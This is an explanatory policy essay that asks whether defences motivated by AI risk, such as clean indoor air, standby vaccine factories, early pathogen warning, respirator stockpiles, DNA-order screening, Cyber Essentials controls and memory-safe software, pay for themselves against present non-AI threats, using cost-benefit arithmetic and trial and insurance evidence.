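Criminals already use AI, so it gets harder every year to say which losses count as present non-AI threats. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to fake videos of celebrities recommending a fund. Business email compromise involving AI cost $30 million, 1% of all losses from that crime. Sixteen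 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported a loss.

These figures are probably too low, since people can only report AI if they notice it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion in AI losses is not an independent check, because it applies the same 4% share to a larger total.

There are at least four ways to define which losses an AI defence may take credit for preventing. The table applies each to a hypothetical measure that costs $1.5 billion a year and prevents a tenth of reported American cybercrime losses. It uses 2022 losses as the level before generative AI, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year.

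| Baseline | Losses counted | Yearly saving | Result at a cost of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 losses | $10.3 billion | $1.0 billion | Fails |
| 2025 losses without those that victims linked to AI | $20.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Passes |
| All 2025 losses | $20.9 billion | $2.1 billion | Passes |
| Forecast for 2028, at the growth rate since 2022 | About $42 billion | $4.2 billion | Passes |

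Using 2022 as the baseline means attributing all growth in losses since then to AI, which is hard to defend. Reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and by between 21% and 33% in each year since. These figures don't show how much AI added, because losses were growing faster before generative AI was widely available.

Subtracting the AI-related losses avoids that problem but depends on victims knowing that AI was involved. The measure in the table fails if AI played a part in more than 28% of losses by value. That would mean victims recognised AI in less than about a sixth of the money they lost to it, which is plausible given convincing fake videos and automated conversations. However, AI didn't necessarily cause every loss it played a part in. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write his letters might have written them himself and cheated many of the same people. The strict definition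 would subtract only the extra losses that AI caused, which nobody has measured.

The forecast can make almost any defence look worthwhile, but it reintroduces the disagreement that the test is supposed to avoid. If losses keep growing because AI makes fraud cheaper, someone who doubts AI's importance has no reason to accept the $42 billion figure.

The best baseline for persuading a sceptic is probably today's total losses, with the AI-related part shown separately. The sceptic may doubt a future catastrophe but can hardly doubt money that people have already lost. The analyst should also check whether the defence works against AI-assisted crime. Training people to look for clumsy spelling, for example, might have prevented a tenth of losses in 2022 and much less now.

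Baselines also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose filters cost 80 a year over a 20-year life and save 100 a year in influenza losses. If a better vaccine halves those losses after ten years, the average saving falls to 75 a year, which is less than the filters cost.

### Whose losses, and the value of a life

A software company might spend $20 million a year on releasing its updates in stages, so that a faulty one crashes a few computers instead of millions. If this prevents $300 million a year in losses for its customers but only $10 million for the company, the company is $10 million a year worse off, even though the country saves far more than the measure costs. Advocates of public defences usually count losses across the whole country, which makes sense when taxes pay for the defence. But they can't cite the result as proof that firms would gain by paying for the measure themselves.

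National and global totals differ even more. The US government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from around $50 to between $1 and $7 during Trump's first term, mainly because officials counted only damage inside the United States and used a higher discount rate. Whether to count losses abroad also matters for pandemics, because most of the people an American early-warning system might save live in other countries.

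The answer also depends on the value placed on a death. US agencies use roughly $13 million, which is what 100,000 people would pay in total if each paid $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying. Glennerster and colleagues used $1.3 million because they were estimating losses for the whole world, and people with lower incomes can pay less to reduce a risk. Their parameters imply an average of about 240,000 pandemic deaths a year worldwide, or about 10,000 in the United States if deaths are proportional to population. The next table shows the yearly benefit of a hypothetical defence that costs the United States $5 billion a year and would prevent 5% of these deaths.

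| Deaths counted | At $1.3 million each | At $13 million each |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Whole world | $15.6 billion | $156 billion |

The defence fails only when the analyst counts American deaths alone and values them at the world average, an odd combination. An American agency would normally value American lives at $13 million each, and the defence would then pass by a modest margin. If the agency used $13 million for everyone, the benefit would be 24 times as large. People who value all lives equally may prefer that figure, but it is far more than most of the world's population could pay for the protection. National figures also leave out an indirect benefit, because an outbreak stopped abroad can't spread to the country that paid for the warning system.

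Valuing years of life instead of deaths lowers the estimated losses from seasonal influenza, which can change whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose filters in a city's care homes cost $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths among people with about eight years left to live. At $13 million per death, the benefit is $130 million. Dividing the $13 million by the 40 or so years that a middle-aged adult can expect to live gives $325,000 per year of life, and the benefit falls to $26 million, which is less than the cost. Many of those who died in the 1918 pandemic were young adults, so counting years of life gives severe pandemics more weight relative to seasonal influenza and weakens the seasonal part of the case, which has the best data.

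The global view also complicates counting fraud losses. Most people would rightly give no weight to a criminal's gain, but an economist who gave it full weight would see hardly any loss to the world, because the stolen money still exists. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of them to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to run them. A global count should include the harm to those workers, which reported losses leave out.

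### Later benefits and side costs

Discounting reduces the value of later benefits, so it matters most for defences with a high purchase price and a long life. Suppose a ventilation system costs 1,000 to install and saves 90 a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 3% the savings are worth about 1,340 today, which is more than the installation cost, but at 7% they are worth about 950, which is less. American agencies have commonly used both rates. In the data Aldy and colleagues collected, EPA's 2008 limit on lead in the air has a net cost of about $90 million a year at 7% and a net benefit at 3%. The choice of rate affects an emergency patching campaign much less, because most of its benefits arrive within months.

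Harmful side effects should be counted for the same reason as beneficial ones. Limits on pollution from cement plants increased electricity use and therefore carbon dioxide emissions, and limits on overfishing in one case increased air pollution from fishmeal factories. Analysts of AI defences would need to subtract the energy used for ventilation and the delays DNA screening causes honest researchers.

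Governments don't always treat side benefits and side costs alike. In 2020, EPA refused to count cleaner air in the mercury decision, but it counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion in a rule on car emissions. The Supreme Court's majority wrote in 2015 that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost". The *Michigan v. EPA* comment warns that courts could come to exclude side benefits while still counting side costs. Few public-health defences would pass a cost-benefit test under such a rule.

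Small inconveniences can add up to a large side cost. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees pays $60,000 a year for a system that requires staff to confirm each login on their phones, which prevents $150,000 a year in losses from break-ins. If everyone logs in five times each working day and each confirmation takes ten seconds, staff spend about 3,500 hours a year on it, worth roughly $174,000 at $50 an hour. The system then costs more than it saves. If staff confirm only one login a day, the time costs about $35,000 and the firm saves money overall.

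## Do defences against pandemics pay off without any AI threat?

Most pandemic plans combine five defences: cleaner indoor air, early warning of new germs, stockpiled respirators, standby vaccine factories, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The Institute for Progress recommends some version of each. Cleaner air has the most obvious benefit in an ordinary winter, but its field results have been the most disappointing of the five.

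### Clean air in experiments and in care homes

Conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps can harm eyes and skin, so installers keep the light away from people, for example inside a box with a fan. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, which appears to be safe within regulatory limits, so they can shine directly into an occupied room.

Engineers compare lamps, filters and ventilation by air changes per hour, the number of times clean air replaces the air in a room each hour, or the equivalent in disinfection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends five. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which far-UVC was equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes per hour, and another, in an occupied space, that reported 1,480. Buterin's estimate that cleaner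 air could cut transmission by a factor of 4 seems cautious by comparison.

The trials in care homes found much less benefit. The largest ran in England from 2021 to 2024, as the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports. Across 91 homes with 1,158 participating residents, researchers randomly chose 47 homes to get portable HEPA filters, which trap very small particles, for one winter. Each of these homes had up to five filters in shared rooms and one in each of up to 16 bedrooms. The filters made no difference to residents' respiratory infections, hospital admissions or antibiotic prescriptions, or to staff sick days. An Australian trial of a finer grade of filter also found no clear difference in infections between groups, according to Scimex's *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections*, though people who stayed in the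 trial to the end had fewer infections.

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet units in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four South Australian homes. They divided each home into two zones and switched the units on in one zone at a time, swapping every few weeks over seven cycles. They counted 248 infections with the units off and 227 with them on, a reduction of about 9%, with an uncertainty range from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. They added a second analysis because the trial had lasted longer than planned. It found 12% fewer infections per week, a statistically significant difference, but it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis because it was chosen after the fact.

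Only the Danish far-UVC trial by Kristensen and colleagues found a large effect, and it was not randomized. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the first home but only 31% lower in the second, and the uncertainty range for the second included no effect. If the lamps caused the reduction, the second home should have done at least as well as the first. The first home also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the second cleaned them weekly. The count included urinary infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

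### Why the gap is so wide

A standard model of airborne infection, named after William Wells and Richard Riley, puts a person's chance of infection in a room at 1 − e^(−k/A). A is the number of air changes per hour, and k combines the number of infectious people, how much virus they breathe out, and how long the person stays. When the risk is small it is close to k/A, so doubling the clean air halves it. Suppose a room already has a air changes and a device adds b. If the device runs for a share u of the time, and residents catch a share s of their infections from the air in treated rooms, the reduction in all infections is roughly

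s × u × b / (a + b)

The next table takes a as 1. The values of s are guesses.

| Device | b | u | s | Fewer infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small filter, on a fifth of the time | 1.5 | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Same filter, always on | 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Filter that meets the CDC's standard | 5 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Far-UVC, lowest experimental figure | 35 | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| Far-UVC, highest experimental figure | 1,480 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
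| Far-UVC in common rooms only | 35 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The large experimental figures hardly matter, because once a room has five or ten air changes an hour, nearly all the remaining infections come from somewhere else, such as an untreated bedroom, a carer's hands or a visitor's cough. Lamps can't prevent more than the share s of infections, so an 88% reduction from lamps in common rooms is hard to believe. For the same reason, the Australian trial, which Shoubridge and colleagues sized to detect a 50% reduction, was too small to detect the effect that units in corridors and dining rooms could plausibly have.

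The first row resembles the English trial. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time, and that staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise. Two air-quality scientists outside the trial, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, separately calculated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour. Some residents moved the filters or switched them off, in one case to save electricity. Bristol's announcement described compliance as high, but the published paper reported low adherence.

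Allen concludes that the trial tested small filters that were often off. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, says it shows what filters do in real care homes, with all their difficulties. Both are right, but the co-benefit test should use Hay's figure, because a city that buys portable filters will also have to deal with noise and residents who unplug them. Ventilation built into the walls would avoid much of this but cost more.

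Bristol estimates that English care homes would save £30 million a year by not buying the filters. If that sum covers all of the roughly 400,000 residents, the filters cost £75 per resident a year. Residents in the Australian trial caught about 0.87 respiratory infections each per year when the units were off. At that rate, filters have to prevent about 9% of infections to break even if preventing one is worth £1,000, about 17% if it is worth £500, and about 3% if it is worth £3,000. The English trial found no reduction and the Australian one found about 9%, so the filters may or may not be worth buying for care homes.

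Trials in single buildings can't test the case for cleaning a whole country's air. Each infection that filters prevent also prevents the infections that person would have caused. Suppose each case of influenza infects 1.3 others at the start of an outbreak. In the simplest epidemic model, about 42% of people eventually catch it. If cleaner air cut the 1.3 by 10%, to 1.17, that share would fall to 28%. This would require cleaner air in most places where people meet, including homes, whereas staff and visitors kept bringing infections into the care homes from outside. By the older estimates, influenza and colds together cost the United States about $127 billion a year. To break even, a national programme that cost $10 billion a year would have to prevent 8% of those losses, or 15% if the total leaves out the value of lives.

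### Vaccine factories on standby

It took about two years from the discovery of Covid-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Most of that time went on scaling up production, because factories need months to install new lines and train staff. Glennerster and colleagues propose building the factories before the next pandemic and paying their owners to keep part of them ready.

Capacity to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year would cost $60 billion, assuming an average of $2.50 per course. Equipment wears out at 8% a year, so upkeep would add about $5 billion annually. A third of the capacity would make mRNA vaccines, which are easier to switch from one virus to another, and the rest would use older methods, because nobody knows in advance which type will work. Drug companies could rent the production lines between pandemics.

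The programme would reach 70% of people about seven months sooner than a rush to build factories that started only after the pandemic had begun.

| Present value, billions of dollars | With standby capacity | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after rent | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Losses prevented in the next pandemic | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The programme would therefore break even if it prevented only 6.5% of the extra losses in the table. Glennerster and colleagues also changed their assumptions one at a time until the programme's costs exceeded its benefits. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimate, or the share of harm left for vaccines to prevent would have to fall from 50% to 3%. Even if deaths count for nothing, the savings in output and schooling exceed the programme's costs, so the result does not depend on the value placed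 on a life, as it does in many other cases.

The assumption that rent recovers 70% of the cost of building and maintaining the lines looks generous. If nobody ever rented them, the cost in the table would rise from $50 billion to about $153 billion, but the programme would still be about $400 billion better than waiting.

These figures come from a model, and nobody has run a standby system on this scale. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had contracts to keep vaccine capacity in reserve, but during the Covid-19 pandemic, contamination at its plant spoiled its production of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues want the reserved lines to make other vaccines in normal years to expose faults early. They also assume a 20% chance that no vaccine works, and that only 30% of capacity would be ready to make a successful one immediately.

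Nobody has bought this already, probably because a company or country that did would capture only part of the benefit. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2021 each course of yearly capacity was worth $5,800 to society. A company that invested years ahead would capture almost none of that value. Countries also have a reason to wait for each other, because one that builds early competes less for scarce supplies later, which helps the others. Even so, the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, or $183 per person, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

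Each step in expanding the programme also brings a net gain. Half the capacity would cost $30 billion up front and bring a net gain of $303 billion, and the second half would add $201 billion. Expanding to 45 billion courses would cost another $53 billion and add a further $201 billion. Someone who gives the AI threat no weight should therefore want a larger programme than the one Glennerster and colleagues chose as their main case, which they kept smaller partly because of political limits.

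### Days of warning

The Institute for Progress proposes spending $80 million a year to add metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to existing CDC monitoring.

If a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 comes once in 105 years, a system that costs $80 million a year would cost $8.4 billion per pandemic. Covid-19 cost the world an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output. If the United States bore a quarter of that, it lost about $3.1 billion a day over three years. The system would pay for itself if it shortened such a pandemic by just under three days, even without counting the lives saved.

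The evidence on warning times comes mainly from Covid-19. In New Haven, Connecticut, in 2020, the amount of virus in sewage sludge rose zero to two days before positive tests did, counting tests by the day the swab was taken, and one to four days before hospital admissions. It rose six to eight days before published case numbers, because test results took time to report. A CDC programme that tested volunteers arriving at American airports reported one version of the Omicron variant seven days before anyone else in the country, and a second version 43 days before.

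In each case scientists knew which virus they were looking for. A new virus is harder to notice because it makes up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage until many people have it. Somebody must then recognise it as dangerous.

An early warning also has no value unless somebody acts on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the United States declared a national emergency in March. If officials act on only one early warning in five, each warning they act on has to shorten the pandemic by about two weeks for the system to cover its cost. The nationwide system that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want, with legal requirements for coverage and detection times, would presumably cost more than $80 million. At ten times that price, it would have to shorten the pandemic by 27 days, or more if officials often ignored its warnings.

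### Respirators for whom?

A stockpile of respirators, which are masks that seal against the face and filter the wearer's air, matters mainly in the first months of a pandemic, before factories catch up with demand. Glennerster and colleagues consider spare capacity for protective equipment less valuable than spare vaccine capacity because manufacturers can expand production of protective equipment more easily.

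Suppose a reusable respirator with spare filters costs $4 a year to buy, store and replace, and halves its wearer's risk of infection. Suppose also that 0.2% of infected people of working age die, and that each death prevented is worth $13 million. The yearly benefit then depends on how severe pandemics are and on the wearer's chance of infection during the shortage, for which the table uses assumed values. In the third column, every pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 counts as exactly that bad. In the last, severity varies as in Glennerster and colleagues' estimates, which makes these pandemics nearly nine times as deadly as Covid-19 on average.

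| Wearer | Chance of infection during the shortage | Yearly benefit, pandemics like Covid-19 | Yearly benefit, historical severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and care staff | 10% | $12 | $107 |
| Other workers who meet the public | 2% | $2.50 | $21 |
| People who can stay at home | 0.5% | $0.60 | $5 |

The risk of a repeat of Covid-19 is enough to justify respirators for hospital and care staff, but not for shop assistants or bus drivers. The risk of rare, severe pandemics justifies them for those workers too, and only just for everyone else. The case for everyone else is fragile because people may forget where they put a mask they keep at home.

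The assumed effect could also be too high. A large American trial published in 2019 found that health workers who wore disposable respirators near patients caught influenza about as often as those who wore medical masks, 8.2% against 7.2%. Some workers probably caught it at home or in the staff room, where they wore neither. In a shortage the alternative may be a worn-out mask or none, so the trial doesn't show how much a stockpile is worth. For hospital and care staff, respirators need to prevent 16% of infections to pay for themselves if pandemics are like Covid-19, and about 2% if they match historical severity.

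Some equipment is worth buying only against a far deadlier disease. Suppose powered respirators that block 95% of infections cost $100 a year for each worker who keeps electricity and water running. At historical severity, and with the same 2% chance of infection, each would return about $41 a year. To cover the rest of the cost, a pandemic that killed a fifth of those it infected would have to come at least once in about 840 years. Extending the historical curve past the worst pandemic on record gives roughly one in 2,000 years. This calculation counts only the workers' own lives, and the better reason to protect them is that a city without water would lose many more people. But the pandemics of the past century, including that of 1918, did not keep enough of these workers at home to cut off a city's water, so this benefit also depends on a disease unlike any on record.

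### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening does nothing against viruses that jump from animals to people, influenza, or germs that escape from laboratories that already hold them. Its present benefit comes almost entirely from guarding against people who would use synthetic DNA to do harm without help from AI.

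Past biological attacks offer no support for screening DNA orders. The Rajneesh group got its salmonella from a medical supplier, Aum Shinrikyo grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and the FBI traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to an American military laboratory, so screening would have stopped none of them. But it is possible to build a virus from ordered DNA. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered by post, at a cost of about $100,000.

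Many DNA synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily, but screening can miss dangerous sequences. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 providers shipped them.

Screening costs a provider mostly staff time. Suppose a company receives 200,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and a specialist spends an hour on each flagged order at $75. The reviews cost $150,000, or 75 cents per order received. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want providers to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, which would catch more disguised orders and probably flag more innocent ones. If the software flagged 5%, reviews would cost $3.75 per order received, and honest researchers would also face delays. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would also require makers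 of benchtop DNA synthesizers to check their customers and build in blocks on dangerous sequences, because an attacker with such a machine can make DNA without a provider. They propose tax credits and protection from liability to offset the burden on organisations that adopt safeguards.

In the United States, a general requirement for providers to screen customers and orders was still a proposal in August 2026. Recommendations that oliviahelens helped write call for Congress to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would impose this requirement, and for the White House science office to issue the screening framework that an executive order had requested.

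Suppose screening costs the industry and its customers $50 million a year and would stop half of the attacks that rely on ordered DNA. If each successful attack did $1 trillion of harm, screening would break even if one attack would otherwise succeed every 10,000 years on average. Screening is cheap enough to be justified even if the probability of an attack is very small, but any estimate of that probability is a guess.

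The co-benefit test gives people who doubt that AI matters much for bioterrorism a reason to support screening DNA orders. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the dangerous information is already on the internet, an attack with ordered DNA is largely a present non-AI threat, and preventing it counts towards N. If AI supplies what attackers lack, most of that benefit moves to A, which the test leaves out. The more someone thinks AI adds to the threat, the less of the benefit the test counts, even though the case for screening gets stronger.

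### Ranking the five

The ranking below reflects how much would have to go wrong before a defence stopped paying for itself against present threats.

| Rank | Defence | Yearly cost | Evidence of effect | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standby vaccine capacity | $5 billion, after $60 billion up front | Model only, vaccines seven months sooner | 6.5% of the modelled extra benefit |
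| 2 | Respirators for hospital and care staff | About $4 each (assumed) | No clear gain over medical masks against influenza | 16% fewer infections in a shortage like that of Covid-19 |
| 3 | Early warning | $80 million | Up to 8 days from sewage, 7 and 43 from travellers, for a known virus | A Covid-like pandemic three days shorter |
| 4 | Portable air filters in English care homes | £30 million | No reduction in England, about 9% with ultraviolet units in Australia | 9% fewer infections, at £1,000 each |
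| 5 | DNA screening | $50 million (assumed) | No recorded attack that it would have stopped | One $1 trillion attack attempted per 10,000 years |

Respirators for hospital staff rank first and warning systems second, because respirators are useful even if a government is slow to react, whereas a warning is not. Clean air ranks third, though the choice between it and warning systems is close. The losses it would prevent are the best documented of all, but there is doubt about whether the equipment works in use. DNA screening ranks last despite its very low price, because nobody knows whether there is any present loss for it to prevent.

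Clean air is also the defence whose ranking could change soonest. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the protocol for a randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes, describes the lamps' clinical benefit as unproven. The plan is to compare them with identical-looking placebo lamps over three years and then analyse the costs. The Institute for Progress wants the government to pay for large trials of far-UVC and other air-cleaning methods, but in the same recommendations it asks Congress to give buildings incentives to buy these technologies. It would be cheaper to wait for the trial results before offering the incentives, but the AI threat may be too urgent to allow that.

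## Do defences against hacking, fraud and outages pay off without any AI threat?

The evidence on cyber defences covers many more organisations than the trials of air filters do, because insurers know which customers made a claim after being hacked and can find out what security those customers had. But nobody assigned the security measures at random. A firm that installs updates promptly probably also hires good IT staff and tests its backups, and any of these habits could explain a low number of claims.

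### What basic controls achieve

Cyber Essentials is a British government certification scheme with five requirements: firewalls, securely configured devices, accounts that give people only the access they need, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The scheme covers common attacks that use ready-made tools but, according to the evaluation, does not address advanced targeted attacks.

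The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given other figures. Its *Annual Review 2022* put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. Two years later it cited 92%, a number from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The UK government has since said the 92% figure proves that the scheme works. The five controls changed little over that period, so the rise probably reflects who held certificates, how the insurer counted, or a small number of claims.

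Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that firms that join the scheme may already be more inclined towards security. However, 35% of the users it surveyed said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Separate claims figures for these firms would give a better estimate of what the scheme itself achieves, because they did not join out of caution. Firms that win government contracts may still be better run than most.

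Supporters also overstate the protection when they say that the controls stop 99% of vulnerabilities. The figure comes from a test of 200 real software flaws picked at random, of which 137 could affect four imaginary firms. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, points out that the calculation assumed firms install updates on time, which many don't. The calculation also relied on a random sample, while attackers choose the flaws that suit them and use only about 5% of all flaws.

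The review found that reducing what attackers can reach from the internet and installing updates quickly were the two habits most consistently associated with fewer incidents. In one insurance study, organisations that used "hardening techniques", such as switching off unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. In another, organisations running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make one.

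Multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a break-in by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts, but it had the smallest effect of eleven controls when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations. Perhaps this is because many firms require it for some accounts but not others. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* similarly reports that, in Marsh's 2025 study, controls needed full deployment and proper configuration to work well. A certificate based on a firm's own assessment could easily miss such gaps.

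### Software without memory flaws

Many serious software flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses memory. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters and somebody sends it 120. In C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in, the extra 20 characters can overwrite whatever is stored next to the name unless the program checks the length. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this kind of error, mostly by rejecting the faulty program or stopping it before it can do damage.

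Google has favoured memory-safe languages for new Android code since 2019. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the 2025 share below 20%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, so their share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

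Google's engineers have found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and researchers have had longer to search the older C and C++ code. But even if Rust's true rate were five times higher, it would be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

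Security usually costs extra, but writing new code in Rust seems to save money as well. Vander Stoep, who works on Android, reports that engineers have to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that reviewing Rust code takes about 25% less time. If other companies had the same experience and the savings covered the cost of training programmers, writing new code in Rust would pass the co-benefit test even without counting the attacks it prevented.

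This evidence is much less relevant to translating old code, and the Institute for Progress wants to translate hundreds of millions of lines of it. Android's engineers avoided full rewrites because people find and fix the flaws in old code over time, so most of the benefit comes from writing new code safely. Removing the flaws that remain would have to justify the cost of a translation. Translation would probably be more valuable for neglected software exposed to the internet than for old code that experts have examined for years.

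### The sum for a medium-sized firm

A British firm with 50 to 249 employees that is considering Cyber Essentials could start with the average cost and likelihood of an attack. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) puts the average cost of a significant attack, one costing at least £500, at almost £195,000. It puts the national total at £14.7 billion a year, which implies about 75,000 such attacks. The impact assessment by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), equates 43% of businesses with about 612,000 firms, which implies about 1.4 million in total. Roughly 5.3% of businesses therefore suffer a significant attack each year, if none suffers more than one.

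In the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 65% of medium-sized firms reported some kind of breach or attack, compared with 43% of all businesses. If significant attacks follow the same ratio, about 8% of medium-sized firms suffer one each year.

expected annual loss = 0.08 × £195,000 = £15,600

Pye Tait Consulting gives £6,267 as the average cost of certification and the controls for a medium-sized firm. Counting all of that as a yearly cost, the controls break even if they prevent

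£6,267 / £15,600 = 40%

of the losses. The next table compares this with the evidence on their effect.

| Source of the estimate | Losses prevented | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled insurer's claims | 92% | £14,400 | £8,100 |
| Claims under the same policy | 80% | £12,500 | £6,200 |
| Same, if joiners would have made half as many claims anyway | 60% | £9,400 | £3,100 |
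| Survey of firms with six easy controls, where 42% were victims instead of 80% | 48% | £7,400 | £1,100 |

The benefit of the controls exceeds the break-even level in every row, but only narrowly in the last. In the third row, certified firms make 20 claims for every 100 by other firms, and would have made 50 without the scheme, so the scheme prevents 60% of them. The benefit to an ordinary firm would fall to the break-even level only if joiners would have made a third as many claims as other firms even without the certificate. A firm that is already that careful would gain little from joining, though it would also have less left to pay for.

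The figure of £195,000 is less certain than the others because it averages firms of all sizes and includes attacks that these controls would not stop. Ransomware hit 1% of British businesses in the latest survey, down from 3%, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*. The average cost of recovery was about $1.5 million in Sophos' *State of Ransomware in UK 2026* (2026), which covers firms with 100 to 5,000 employees. As a rough check, multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $15,000 a year from ransomware alone. The true figure is probably lower, because Sophos sells security products and many of the firms in its report are larger than this one.

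Few organisations have the controls, which is odd if they are such a good purchase. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Lack of awareness is part of the reason, since only 12% of businesses in DSIT's survey had heard of Cyber Essentials or the government's other main guidance. But staying out may be sensible for the smallest firms. The controls cost a firm with fewer than ten employees £1,894 on average. If such a firm had a 5% yearly chance of losing £20,000 (an invented figure), its expected loss would be £1,000, and even perfect protection would not cover the cost.

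The controls also do little against business email compromise when the criminal doesn't need to break in. A cheap defence is for the firm to phone the supplier on a number it already has before changing the supplier's bank details. If a firm handles 200 such changes a year and each call takes five minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour, the calls cost £500 a year, so they break even if they prevent one £50,000 theft every 100 years.

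### Why a firm should spend much less than it expects to lose

An expected loss of £15,600 does not justify spending £15,600 on security. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a model that shows how far below the expected loss the best budget lies. They assumed that extra spending always reduces the chance of a breach, but by less and less. In one version, each extra pound removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If E is the expected loss without extra security, z the amount spent and k the productivity of the spending, the firm's total cost is

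z + E × e^(−kz)

This is lowest when z = ln(kE) / k. As a share of the expected loss, the best budget is ln(kE) / (kE), which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The share is small both when protection is very effective, because a little is enough, and when it is weak, because buying much of it is a waste. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for a second family of formulas.

For the medium-sized firm, the limit is about £5,700 a year, slightly less than the £6,267 that certification costs. If the firm could buy any part of the package, its best budget would depend on how well the whole package works. The best budget would be about £5,400 if the whole package prevents 80% of losses. If it prevents only 40%, and so barely breaks even, the best budget would be about £3,000, spent on the most useful part.

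The 37% limit follows from the model's formulas and does not hold for every measure. Some protection can only be bought whole, and if a single measure cost 90% of the expected loss but removed all of the risk, a firm should buy it. The model still corrects a common error in arguments for cyber spending, which is to treat a large loss as proof that a similarly large budget would pay off.

### When the victims are somebody else's customers

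Gordon and Loeb's basic model includes only the firm's own losses. In 2024, for example, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. DSIT puts the company's loss at £32.7 million, compared with a profit of £4.3 million in 2023. Hospitals also postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the company's accounts leave out most of that harm.

Suppose each postponement cost patients and hospitals £1,000, and the chance of such an attack was 2% a year. The company's expected loss would be £654,000 a year, but society's would be £874,000. A measure that cost £400,000 a year and halved the risk would save the company £327,000 a year and society £437,000. So, as with staged software updates, the company would lose money by adopting the measure, but a regulator would be right to require it. Hospitals could demand better security in their contracts,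 but DSIT argues that they and other essential services often have too little bargaining power over critical suppliers.

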